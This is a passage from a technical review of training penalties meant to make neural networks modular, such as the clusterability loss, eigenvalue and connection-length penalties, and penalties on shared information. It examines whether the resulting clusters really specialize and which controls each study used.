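In the workshop paper, Golechha and colleagues reported a clusterability of 0.99 for their trained networks, which performed similarly to the original models. If they calculated this from raw weights, as the formula indicates, it doesn't show that little weight remained between clusters. If 0.99 is instead a share of squared weight, a typical connection inside a cluster was about 17 times as strong as one between clusters.

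### How clusterable the language models became

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, which means training an already trained model further. The table shows the clusterability of Pythia-70m before and after two rounds of fine-tuning with the penalty. The last column, calculated from C, is the ratio of the typical connection strength inside clusters to that between clusters, assuming equal-sized clusters.

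| Clusters | Chance | C before | C after | Strength ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 7.7 |
| **4** | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 9.2 |
| **5** | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 10.2 |
| **6** | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| **8** | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 11.1 |

The final C is slightly lower with eight clusters than with two because there were more connections between clusters, though these were relatively weaker. The lower C doesn't mean that the penalty worked less well.

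In GPT-2-small, the researchers penalized the weights into and out of each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the fully connected part of a transformer layer. They trained until clusterability stopped improving or performance began to fall. The input weights could become more clusterable than the output weights in every layer except the first. Clusters can still exchange information through the attention layers, which move it between words, so a high C for the MLP weights doesn't mean the clusters are isolated from each other across the whole model.

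The penalty made every component of a small transformer fully clusterable, and the network still learned to add numbers modulo 113. It represented the numbers as waves, much as networks trained without the penalty do, so the penalty changed its wiring without obviously changing its algorithm. The February version doesn't report the effect of removing a cluster from this network, so we don't know whether each cluster handles particular frequencies.

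### The case for specialized clusters

Golechha and colleagues tested each cluster in the CIFAR-10 network with ON-interventions, which keep only that cluster, and OFF-interventions, which remove it, and recorded the accuracy on each label. The network could still classify some labels with only one cluster, and it failed on some labels when one cluster was missing. Cluster 0 seemed to handle ships and cluster 1 trucks, while cluster 3 was necessary and sufficient for deer. They found similar patterns on MNIST. In February they listed specialized clusters among the penalty's benefits for interpretability.

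They also noticed that the ship cluster helped with airplanes and birds, and suggested this was because all three have a pointed front. Blue backgrounds are at least as likely an explanation, as in the mask experiments described earlier.

A cluster could seem sufficient for a label partly because it favors that label on every image, as in the earlier example of ON-interventions. These networks had no biases in their fully connected layers, but ReLU activations are never negative, so a cluster whose outgoing weights mostly favor "ship" could still push the prediction toward "ship" on any image.

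The intact network had an accuracy above 95 percent on every label. This is surprisingly high for a network with a single convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, and may have been measured on the training images. If so, the interventions partly measured where the network stored memorized examples, and it might recognize new images differently.

The larger problem was how the researchers got from the chart to their claim about the penalty. They argued that the penalty had made the clusters specialize because it had separated them and they served different labels. This follows only if clusters in a network trained without the penalty don't serve different labels to the same degree, which the first two versions did not test. The researchers did train networks without the penalty to compare circuit sizes, including GPT-2 in February. The accuracy of each cluster on each label was the only measurement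 that lacked such a comparison.

### The unpenalized network

In the July version, Golechha and colleagues added the missing test. They ran the same interventions on a CIFAR-10 network trained without the penalty and found its clusters equally specialized. They conclude in the revised abstract that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits".

At the same time, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the workshop paper. They explained in their notice that some of the paper's interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well in further experiments.

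An ordinary network can easily appear to have specialized clusters, even if the clusters are arbitrary. Suppose a network relies on four equally important units for each label, scattered at random over a layer of 64 units. If the layer is cut into four blocks of 16, there is an 18 percent chance that some block contains at least three of the four units for a given label. With ten labels, this will happen for nearly two of them on average. Removing those blocks would hurt accuracy on some labels more than others, and the chart would seem to show a truck cluster or a deer cluster.

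The new result is consistent with the old chart. The clusters in the penalized network may have served different labels, but the chart didn't show that the penalty caused this. An equal result also doesn't prove that the penalty has no effect, since differences between training runs could hide a small one. Averaging the class-wise range over several networks of each kind would show how large such an effect could be.

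Ordinary training can also separate functions in much larger models. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was trained without a modularity penalty, Han and colleagues found that ablating the neurons most important to language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on other language tasks, but by only 0.4 points in other domains. Someone who trained such a model with a clusterability loss and tested only that model could have credited the loss with a separation that ordinary training also produces. But Han and colleagues chose these neurons for their importance, so the result doesn't show that fixed blocks of neurons would also be selective.

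A different control has had a similar effect on claims about mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (June 2026), Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria tested Command A+, which has 128 experts and uses eight for each token, along with one that is always active. They recorded which experts handled which kinds of text. Before removing any experts, they registered six predictions, each linking a family of experts to a language or ability. They then compared the damage from removing each family with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen experts.

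A family counted as selective if the damage to every other ability was at most a third of the damage to its own. Only the Arabic family passed on a separate collection of texts and under a conservative statistical test. Three families passed under a more lenient rule, but the Spanish family passed by only 0.002 and the code family failed by 0.009. Salomone and colleagues compared groups within one model, which controls for the number of experts removed. The July control compared networks trained with and without the penalty, which is necessary to determine what the penalty caused.

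### Gemma and the chemistry questions

The July version also tested Gemma, a family of language models from Google, on chemistry questions. Golechha and colleagues found hardly any specialization among its clusters, and the penalty lowered accuracy on this test.

This result counts against the idea that clusterability reliably produces specialization, but the test was narrow. Because it asked only about chemistry, it could detect a division of labor within chemistry, such as one cluster for reaction equations and another for the names of compounds, but not one between chemistry and poetry. Han and colleagues found neurons that were selective for whole domains, which this test would have missed.

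### Three descriptions of one GPT-2 result

The GPT-2 experiment had an unpenalized control from the beginning, but it is unclear what it measured. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model with the penalty and another without it, both on the same Wikipedia text. They divided the MLP units into four clusters and tested whether each cluster could produce the right answer with the other three turned off. According to the February appendix, they used only samples that the intact model had answered correctly.

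N is a count of clusters for each sample. The penalized model had more samples with N = 1 than the ordinary model and fewer with N = 4. But the two versions of the paper define N in three ways. The February main text defines it as the number of clusters needed for a correct prediction, the July main text as the number that can answer individually, and the appendices of both versions as the number that are not sufficient alone.

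The table shows how the same samples would be counted under each definition.

| Clusters that can answer alone | N as clusters needed | N as clusters able to answer | N as clusters not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only A** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **A, B and C** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **All four** | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **None** | 2 or more | 0 | 4 |

If N is the number of clusters able to answer, N = 1 means only one cluster can. The penalized model would then have a division of labor, and the ordinary model, with many samples at N = 4, would be highly redundant.

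If N is the number of insufficient clusters, N = 1 means that three clusters can each answer alone. The penalized model would then be the redundant one, and many samples in the ordinary model would need several clusters to work together.

The February main text treats N as the number of clusters needed and takes a low N as a sign of specialization. But N is also 1 when any one of three clusters would be enough on its own, so N = 1 under this definition is compatible with either a division of labor or redundancy.

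The February version adds that about 30 percent of samples in the ordinary model relied on all four modules, compared with about 1 percent in the penalized model. "Relied on" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that no single cluster was sufficient, some of those samples might have needed only two clusters, because keeping one cluster at a time can't distinguish a sample that needs two from one that needs all four.

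According to the July version, 80 percent of the samples in layer 5 could not be solved by any single module. Those samples belong in the last row of the table, where clusters have to work together, so they are not evidence that self-sufficient clusters divide the labor or are redundant. If the 80 percent figure describes the penalized model, it is also very far from the 1 percent reported in February.

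The figures could be compatible if they cover different samples, since even an intact language model often predicts the next word incorrectly. Suppose the intact model answers 300 of 1,000 samples correctly, and 200 of those are the only samples that any cluster can answer alone. Then 80 percent of all the samples cannot be answered by any single cluster, but two thirds of the samples that the intact model answers correctly can be. The papers do not show whether this happened, or which definition of N is right.

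Another chart in the February version shows how many samples each cluster contributed to. In the penalized model, the counts were similar for all four clusters, which would happen if the clusters divided the work evenly or if they were interchangeable. Even with an accurate count of N, researchers would need to record which clusters can answer each sample and then check whether different clusters answer different kinds of text to identify a division of labor.

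### Effective circuit size

The claim that remained in all three versions is about the size of the network's circuits. A label's circuit here is what remains after pruning every connection the network doesn't need for that label. The procedure removes connections one at a time, checks the loss and accuracy, and keeps only the connections that contribute. The effective circuit size is the fraction of the network's parameters that remain.

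On CIFAR-10, the unpenalized network's circuits had 33.3 to 90.0 percent more parameters than the clustered network's, depending on the label, and 61.25 percent more on average. That makes the clustered network's circuits about 37 percent smaller. On MNIST, the unpenalized network's circuits were 8.3 to 67.7 percent larger, and 37.5 percent larger on average.

The difference is in the same direction for all 20 labels, which is good evidence that the networks tested differ. But labels in the same network aren't independent, and the February version doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. MATS, the research program where Golechha began the project, still listed the July abstract in October 2026. There appears to be no later version or independent replication.

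The February version also gives the same 20 percentages as the workshop paper, although the penalty formula had changed from raw to squared weights. Newly trained networks would be very unlikely to reproduce all 20, so both versions probably describe the same networks. It is therefore unclear which formula produced the smaller circuits.

The measure also depends on how researchers judge whether a circuit still works. The February version doesn't specify which images they used for each label. If they pruned the truck circuit using only images of trucks, a tiny circuit that always answered "truck" would pass. Both networks would have this problem, so it wouldn't necessarily create a difference between them, but the circuits would be poor evidence of how either network recognizes trucks.

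### Whether the circuits are smaller because fewer weights remain

A penalty that nearly eliminates some connections might make circuits smaller simply by leaving less to prune. Golechha and colleagues argue in the July version that this can't explain their result. They count 1,024 connections between clusters in a network of 271,424 parameters, or 0.4 percent of the network, which seems far too little to explain a difference of 61 percent.

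The count is wrong for a layer that connects 64 units to 64 units. Four equal clusters each contain 16 × 16 = 256 connections, so 1,024 is the number inside clusters. The other 3,072 of the layer's 4,096 connections are between clusters.

The corrected number is 1.1 percent of the network. It could be twice as high, because a total of 271,424 parameters fits a network with two middle layers of 4,096 parameters each, plus 448 parameters in the convolutional layer, 262,144 in the first fully connected layer and 640 in the output layer. If the penalty covered both middle layers, it acted on 6,144 connections between clusters, or 2.3 percent of the network.

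Comparing these small shares with the whole network is misleading, because each label's circuit contained at most about 1 percent of the network, or about 2,700 parameters. Even one layer's connections between clusters therefore outnumber all the parameters in a typical circuit. The more relevant measure is how many of those connections belonged to the circuits of the unpenalized network.

Suppose an unpenalized circuit has 1,600 weights, 60 percent more than the clustered circuit's 1,000. If half of the 1,600 lie in one middle layer and are spread evenly over it, three quarters of those 800 run between clusters. Removing those 600 weights would account for the entire difference. But if the circuit's weights are distributed like the network's parameters, only about 24 lie in that layer and about 18 of them run between clusters, so removing those would directly account for almost none of the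 difference. Reporting each circuit's size layer by layer would show which case is closer to the truth.

The penalty could also shrink circuits indirectly, because a few missing connections in one layer can make a circuit much smaller in the layer before it. If the penalty disconnects a unit in the first fully connected layer from the units a label depends on, pruning can remove all 4,096 of that unit's incoming weights from the label's circuit.

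A useful control would be a network with the same number of connections removed at random. Suppose a label depends on four units in the same cluster, and each unit receives input from only 16 of the 64 units in the previous layer. In the clustered network, all four receive input from the same 16 units. With random wiring, the four together receive input from about 44 different units. If the clustered network had smaller circuits than the random one, the arrangement of the connections would matter as well as their number. If the circuits were equally small, sparsity would be the simpler explanation. The weight-sparse language models described earlier make that explanation a serious possibility, because they had much smaller circuits than ordinary models even though their training did not penalize connections between clusters.

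Golechha and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect clustered networks to be simpler. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function as long as the same units stay on, so the number of possible on/off patterns limits how complicated it can be. They argued that clustering greatly reduces this number because each cluster's patterns can be counted separately and then added. A cluster of eight units has at most 256 patterns, so two such clusters would have at most 512, compared with 65,536 for 16 undivided units.

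However, any pattern in one cluster can occur with any pattern in the other, so the numbers should be multiplied, and the maximum for the whole layer is still 256 × 256 = 65,536. The smaller number applies only to someone who studies each cluster separately. That would be an advantage for interpretability, but it doesn't mean the network as a whole computes a simpler function.

### Small circuits in unspecialized clusters

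Clustering can make circuits smaller without making clusters more specialized, because a circuit's size doesn't depend on which clusters it uses. Suppose a network recognizes trucks with four units, one in each cluster. In an ordinary network, each of these units can receive input from all 64 units in the previous layer, for a total of 256 connections. In a perfectly clustered network, each can receive input from only 16, for a total of 64. The truck circuit is four times smaller in this layer but still relies on all four clusters equally.

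A network could also have ten small circuits, one for each label, all in the same cluster. Removing that cluster would damage performance on every label, so the cluster wouldn't specialize on any of them. The abstracts from 2024 and February 2025 describe the circuits as "different, disjoint, and smaller", but these versions report only their sizes. Testing whether the circuits are disjoint would require measuring how many weights the circuits of different labels share. Mask share, which measures how much of each label's circuit falls inside each cluster, could separately show whether the circuits lie in different clusters.

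## Other modularity penalties and what was measured after training

Other researchers trained networks for modularity before Golechha and colleagues did. Researchers have penalized long connections, large weights anywhere in the network, or information that two groups of units share. Only some of them tested whether the resulting modules did different jobs, and fewer ran the same test on a network trained without the penalty.

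### Making the normalized cut trainable

Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low normalized cut by penalizing eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, the matrix whose eigenvectors spectral clustering uses. Exactly k of the eigenvalues are zero when the graph consists of k pieces with no connections between them, and those k stay small when weak connections join the pieces.

For example, suppose units a₁ and b₁ feed units a₂ and b₂. The connections from a₁ to a₂ and from b₁ to b₂ have strength 1, and the two crossing connections have strength w. Separating the a units from the b units gives a normalized cut of 2w/(1 + w), which is also the second-smallest eigenvalue. Both are 1 when w is 1, 0.4 when w is 0.25, and 0 when there are no crossing connections. The two values usually differ in larger graphs, but by the Cheeger inequality, a graph with a low second eigenvalue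 can be divided in two with a low normalized cut. A later extension of the inequality covers more than two groups.

An eigenvalue λ of a symmetric matrix S also has a simple derivative. If u is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, then

∂λ/∂Sᵢⱼ = uᵢuⱼ

In the example, u is ½ for both a units and −½ for both b units. Lowering the eigenvalue therefore strengthens connections between units with the same sign and weakens connections between units with opposite signs, without anyone having to choose the groups in advance.

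Filan and colleagues trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without it. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 units and classified MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table shows averages before and after pruning 90 percent of the weights, along with the normalized cut of the same networks with their weights shuffled.

| | Normalized cut | Cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
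|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalty, unpruned** | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| **Penalty, unpruned** | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| **No penalty, pruned** | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| **Penalty, pruned** | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the cut in both cases. It did not reduce accuracy before pruning but reduced it by 3.8 points after pruning. Pruning alone lowered the cut more than the penalty alone did.

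However, before pruning, the penalized networks were harder to divide than shuffled versions of themselves, and only one of the ten had a lower cut than all 50 of its shuffles. The penalty had apparently made the weights more uneven, which makes almost any arrangement of them easier to divide, but had not arranged them especially well. After pruning, seven of the ten penalized networks had lower cuts than all their shuffles, compared with four of the ten unpenalized networks.

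These results concern structure, not function. A network could satisfy the penalty by disconnecting a few useless units, since a small isolated piece also produces an eigenvalue of zero. Filan and colleagues had seen something similar in networks with weight decay, where tiny disconnected groups sometimes brought the normalized cut close to zero, and they retrained the affected networks.

They came closest to testing function by changing the task instead of the penalty. Some networks were trained on the two-digit addition task described earlier, which should favor processing the two halves separately. Others were given two digits of the same class and only had to output that class. Relative to their shuffles, the addition networks were more clusterable, but their normalized cuts were no lower. This is weak evidence that tasks with separable parts encourage separate wiring, and it doesn't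 show what any cluster does.

### Penalizing the length of connections

Brains are under pressure to keep connections short because long ones take up energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitated this pressure with brain-inspired modular training. They gave every unit a position in space and minimized

prediction loss + λ × Σ (connection length × absolute weight)

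plus a similar cost on the biases. The length of a connection is the fixed gap between its two layers plus A times the sideways distance between its units. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave two strongly connected units far apart. So every 200 steps or so, the method swaps each of the units with the most total weight with whichever unit in its layer shortens the wiring most. The units keep their connections when they move, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

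Liu and colleagues judged most of the resulting modules by eye. In one task, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4, and the second only on inputs 1 and 3. The drawing of the trained network showed two separate halves with the right inputs in each. A drawing can be good evidence here, since an output can't depend on an input that no path connects to it. But line thickness in the drawings showed connection strength, so a connection that seemed missing may only have been weak.

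The penalty lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. It also raised the loss on three tasks that involved learning formulas, by a factor of about 11 in the worst case, but the loss remained small.

Liu and colleagues ran one ablation test. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 had three visible modules, and removing one of them lowered accuracy from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on the module. The large drops suggest that each module supplies partial evidence and the network adds it up, as in the modular addition networks described earlier. Liu and colleagues compared the modules to voters in a majority vote, but two voters who each knew the answer would still get it right without the third. The modules were clearly important, but the researchers didn't compare them with random groups of units or with modules in a network trained without the penalty. They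 also reported only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each answer.

### Functional clusters and their positions

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, extended the method to a recurrent network that learned 20 simple cognitive tasks. They placed its 400 hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid. After training, the activity of about 100 units still varied noticeably during the tasks. They grouped these units by how much each one's activity varied in each task, then checked whether units in the same group were close together on the grid.

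The first measure of position was the share of isolated units, meaning those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbors. The second was the average size of the groups in space. Both were compared with the values from 10,000 shuffles of the important units' positions. The network trained with the length penalty scored significantly better than its shuffles on both measures, while networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty did not. Results were similar on a harder set of 84 tasks and when the units were arranged in a line.

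This is a well-controlled test of whether related units are near each other, which is what Liu and colleagues mean by anatomical modularity, but it doesn't test whether the penalty made the units more specialized. An ordinary network's units have arbitrary positions, so it would fail this test even if its functional groups were perfectly distinct. Swapping the L1 network's units after training until related ones were adjacent would also improve its score without changing what the units do. Comparing how strongly units favored particular tasks in the three networks would have tested specialization.

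The groups were also defined by activity alone, and nobody ablated them. Groups with different activity may not have different effects, as in the tanh networks described earlier.

### Disabling modules in trained agents

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did intervene on their modules. They applied a related length penalty to small networks that learned to move through grid worlds by trial and error. An algorithm then divided each network into modules using its weights and the correlations between its units.

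Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50 and recorded the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional world, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In a world with two keys, disabling another module reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. In a network with a weaker penalty, the reductions were 91 percent for one module and 42 percent for the other.

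Part of this large effect may come from the intervention itself. If a module's connections lead only to the up and down actions, large negative weights can lower the scores for those actions regardless of what the module computed before. The researchers also ran a more informative test, in which they reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the two-key world, successful up and down moves outnumbered failed ones by 37 to 1 before the reversal, while failures outnumbered successes by 103 to 1 afterward. The agent still moved up and down but usually chose the wrong direction, so the module had been supplying information about which way to go.

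Soligo and colleagues showed these interventions on three example networks. They trained other networks without the distance weighting or without moving units, but used them only to compare structure, not the effects of disabling modules. An ordinary agent might also have had units that mattered mostly for one direction, as the ordinary image classifier in the previous section had clusters that mattered mostly for certain labels. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average success fell by 11.4 percent, 12.5 percent and 0.8 percent in the three worlds.

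### How much comes from sparsity alone

A length penalty discourages long connections, but it also shrinks all weights. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) separated these effects by training five networks on MNIST. One had no penalty, one had only an L1 penalty, one added the distance weighting to the L1 penalty, one added the swaps to the L1 penalty, and one used the full method.

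Nainani then looked for a circuit that detects circles, using pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. Each test ran the network on a 3, replaced one unit's activity with its activity on an 8, and measured how much closer this brought the output to that for the 8. The units with the strongest effect formed the circuit. A second search used pairs such as 9 and 4 to find a circuit for straight lines. The table shows how far each circuit's logits were from those of the whole network, so lower is better.

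| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| **L1 only** | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| **L1 and swaps** | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| **L1 and distance** | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| **Full method** | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The L1 penalty alone produced 86 percent of the full method's improvement for circles and 99 percent for straight lines. The difference for straight lines was well within the margin of error. The margins of error came from resampling images, not from retraining, so even the difference for circles could be specific to these networks. Penalties that shrink weights may also shrink logits, which would make any distance between them look smaller. The two circle circuits had similar accuracy, 97.0 percent for the full method and 96.1 percent for L1 alone.

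This experiment included a control network that is sparse but has no incentive to form groups. The claim that the clusterability loss makes circuits smaller lacks a control like this. The experiment doesn't measure specialization, because the circle circuit could also be essential for recognizing digits without circles.

Shi and colleagues did measure specialization, and as described earlier, it rose under an L1 penalty that used no groups or distances. In the deepest hidden layer, a mild L1 penalty raised their score from 0.277 to only 0.481, and a stronger one raised it to 0.883. Doubling the stronger penalty left the score almost unchanged at 0.874. Each score is the median of 30 networks. An L2 penalty of the same strength as the L1 penalty that gave 0.883 produced larger, less selective subnetworks, which also performed their own operations less accurately.

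A small example shows why L1 and L2 penalties might differ. Suppose two hidden units have to pass on inputs a and b. Each could copy one input with a weight of 1, or one could carry (a + b)/√2 and the other (a − b)/√2. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same. The absolute weights add up to 2 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, so an L1 penalty favors keeping the inputs apart. Lange and colleagues reasoned the same way but found that an L2 penalty raised Q, so the argument isn't decisive for every measure.

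Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested the argument by adding noise to the units of networks that had to learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. When the noise was equally strong in every unit, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty, the networks mixed the four inputs. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, the wiring separated into four channels. Qian and colleagues showed that this second kind of noise acts like a penalty on squared outgoing weights multiplied by activity. They measured only wiring, but in this task separate wiring nearly implies separate function, because each output needs just one input. The same inference wouldn't be safe in an image classifier, where every label depends on the same pixels.

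### Penalizing shared information

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, placed the penalty on activity instead of weights. Their study includes the experiment on separating Lorenz and Rössler signals mentioned in earlier sections. They divided the units of a recurrent network into two equal groups and minimized

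task loss + L2 penalty + λ × estimated mutual information between the groups

Mutual information measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. A second network estimates it by learning to distinguish real pairs of group states, taken from the same moment, from pairs shuffled across time and examples. If T is the score this network gives a pair, the estimate is

average of T on real pairs − ln(average of e^T on shuffled pairs)

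When the groups share no information, real and shuffled pairs look alike and the estimate is close to zero. Training alternates between the two networks. The second adjusts its scores to maximize the estimate, and the first adjusts its activity to lower it.

Tomoda and colleagues computed Q on the correlations between units, using the two assigned groups. In penalized networks, Q was 0.375 on the signal task (± 0.090 over 20 networks). They give no value for unpenalized networks on that task, but on a task that required remembering two independent bits, Q was 0.299 with the penalty and −0.016 without it. They also ran an algorithm that finds groups without using the assignment. On the signal task, the match between its groups and the assigned ones scored 0.926 out of 1 in penalized networks and 0.018 in unpenalized networks.

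They also computed an output separation index from the network's output weights. The index is 0 if both groups divide their weight evenly between the two outputs and 1 if each group connects to only one. It was 0.173 on the signal task, as reported earlier, and 0.526 on the memory task. If the two groups were equally selective, each would have put about 59 percent of its output weight on its preferred output in the signal task and about 76 percent in the memory task.

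### Measuring what the penalty rewards

A measure provides independent evidence of specialization only if a network could satisfy the penalty and still score badly on the measure. By this standard, the correlation-based Q is weak evidence. If two groups share no information, correlations between them are zero, and Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 as long as units within each group still correlate and the groups have equal total correlation. The value of 0.375 therefore shows mainly that the trained network largely satisfies the penalty. The group-finding algorithm used the same correlations, so its agreement adds little evidence.

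Two groups can also be independent without serving different outputs. Suppose a network must output two independent, normally distributed signals, a and b, with equal variance. If every unit in group 1 carries a + b and every unit in group 2 carries a − b, the groups share no information and Q is 0.5. But each output needs both groups equally, so the output separation index is 0. With other kinds of signal, such mixtures would usually share some information, so the penalty would favor separating the signals. Researchers have to check how far it separates them.

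When Tomoda and colleagues removed the L2 penalty but kept the penalty on shared information, the output separation index fell from 0.173 to 0.041, but Q stayed almost the same at 0.380, so Q alone would not have revealed the change. Each group's activity still correlated mostly with one output, so the groups may have carried different signals while the output weights drew on both.

One failed run on the memory task satisfied the penalty in another way. One group did nearly all of the computation, while the other lost most of its connections and produced mostly noise. Noise shares no information with anything, so the penalty was low even though the groups hadn't divided the task. Q would also be low in this case, because the noisy units don't correlate with each other, so Q is close to a restatement of the penalty but not identical to it.

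Tomoda and colleagues also found that Q on the correlations rose early in training, within about 300 steps on the memory task, while Q on the connections rose more slowly. They infer that functional specialization comes first and probably drives the change in wiring. But the penalty acts directly on activity, so one would expect a measure of activity to respond first. A penalty on connections between the groups might reverse the order.

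The output separation index is better evidence because the penalty doesn't include the output weights. But the index only measures connections, and a group with small output weights could still matter if its activity is large. Removing each group and checking how well the network remembers each of the two bits would be a more direct test.

The table compares these methods with the clusterability loss. The controls listed are those for the measure in the same row.

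| Method | Penalty | Measure after training | Control | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eigenvalue penalty**, Filan and colleagues | Small eigenvalues of the connection graph | Normalized cut; no test of function | Unpenalized networks; shuffled weights | Lower cut, with a 3.8-point accuracy loss after pruning |
| **Brain-inspired modular training**, Liu and colleagues | Weight times connection length | Accuracy without one module | None | Accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 34% |
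| **The same method**, Nainani | Weight times connection length | Match between a circuit and the whole network | Unpenalized and L1-only networks | L1 alone gave 86% to 99% of the improvement |
| **Recurrent version**, Liu and colleagues | Weight times connection length, plus L1 | Positions of units with similar task activity | Shuffled positions; L1-only and unpenalized networks | Similar units were close together; no ablation |
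| **Length penalty for agents**, Soligo and colleagues | Logarithmic cost on weight and length | Moves after disabling a module | None | 42% to 95% fewer moves in one direction pair |
| **L1 penalty**, Shi and colleagues | Absolute size of all weights | Concentration of each weight's importance on particular operations | Unpenalized and L2 networks | Rose from 0.277 to 0.883 in the deepest hidden layer |
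| **Activity-dependent noise**, Qian and colleagues | Squared weight times activity | Wiring on a task with four separate functions | Equal noise in all units; linear network | Four separate channels |
| **Shared-information penalty**, Tomoda and colleagues | Mutual information between two groups | Correlation-based Q; output separation | Unpenalized networks, except for Q on the signal task | Q of 0.375; output separation of 0.173, compared with 0.021 |
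| **Clusterability loss**, Golechha and colleagues | Low share of squared weight inside clusters | Accuracy per label with clusters on or off | Unpenalized network, added in July 2025 | No more specialization than without the penalty |
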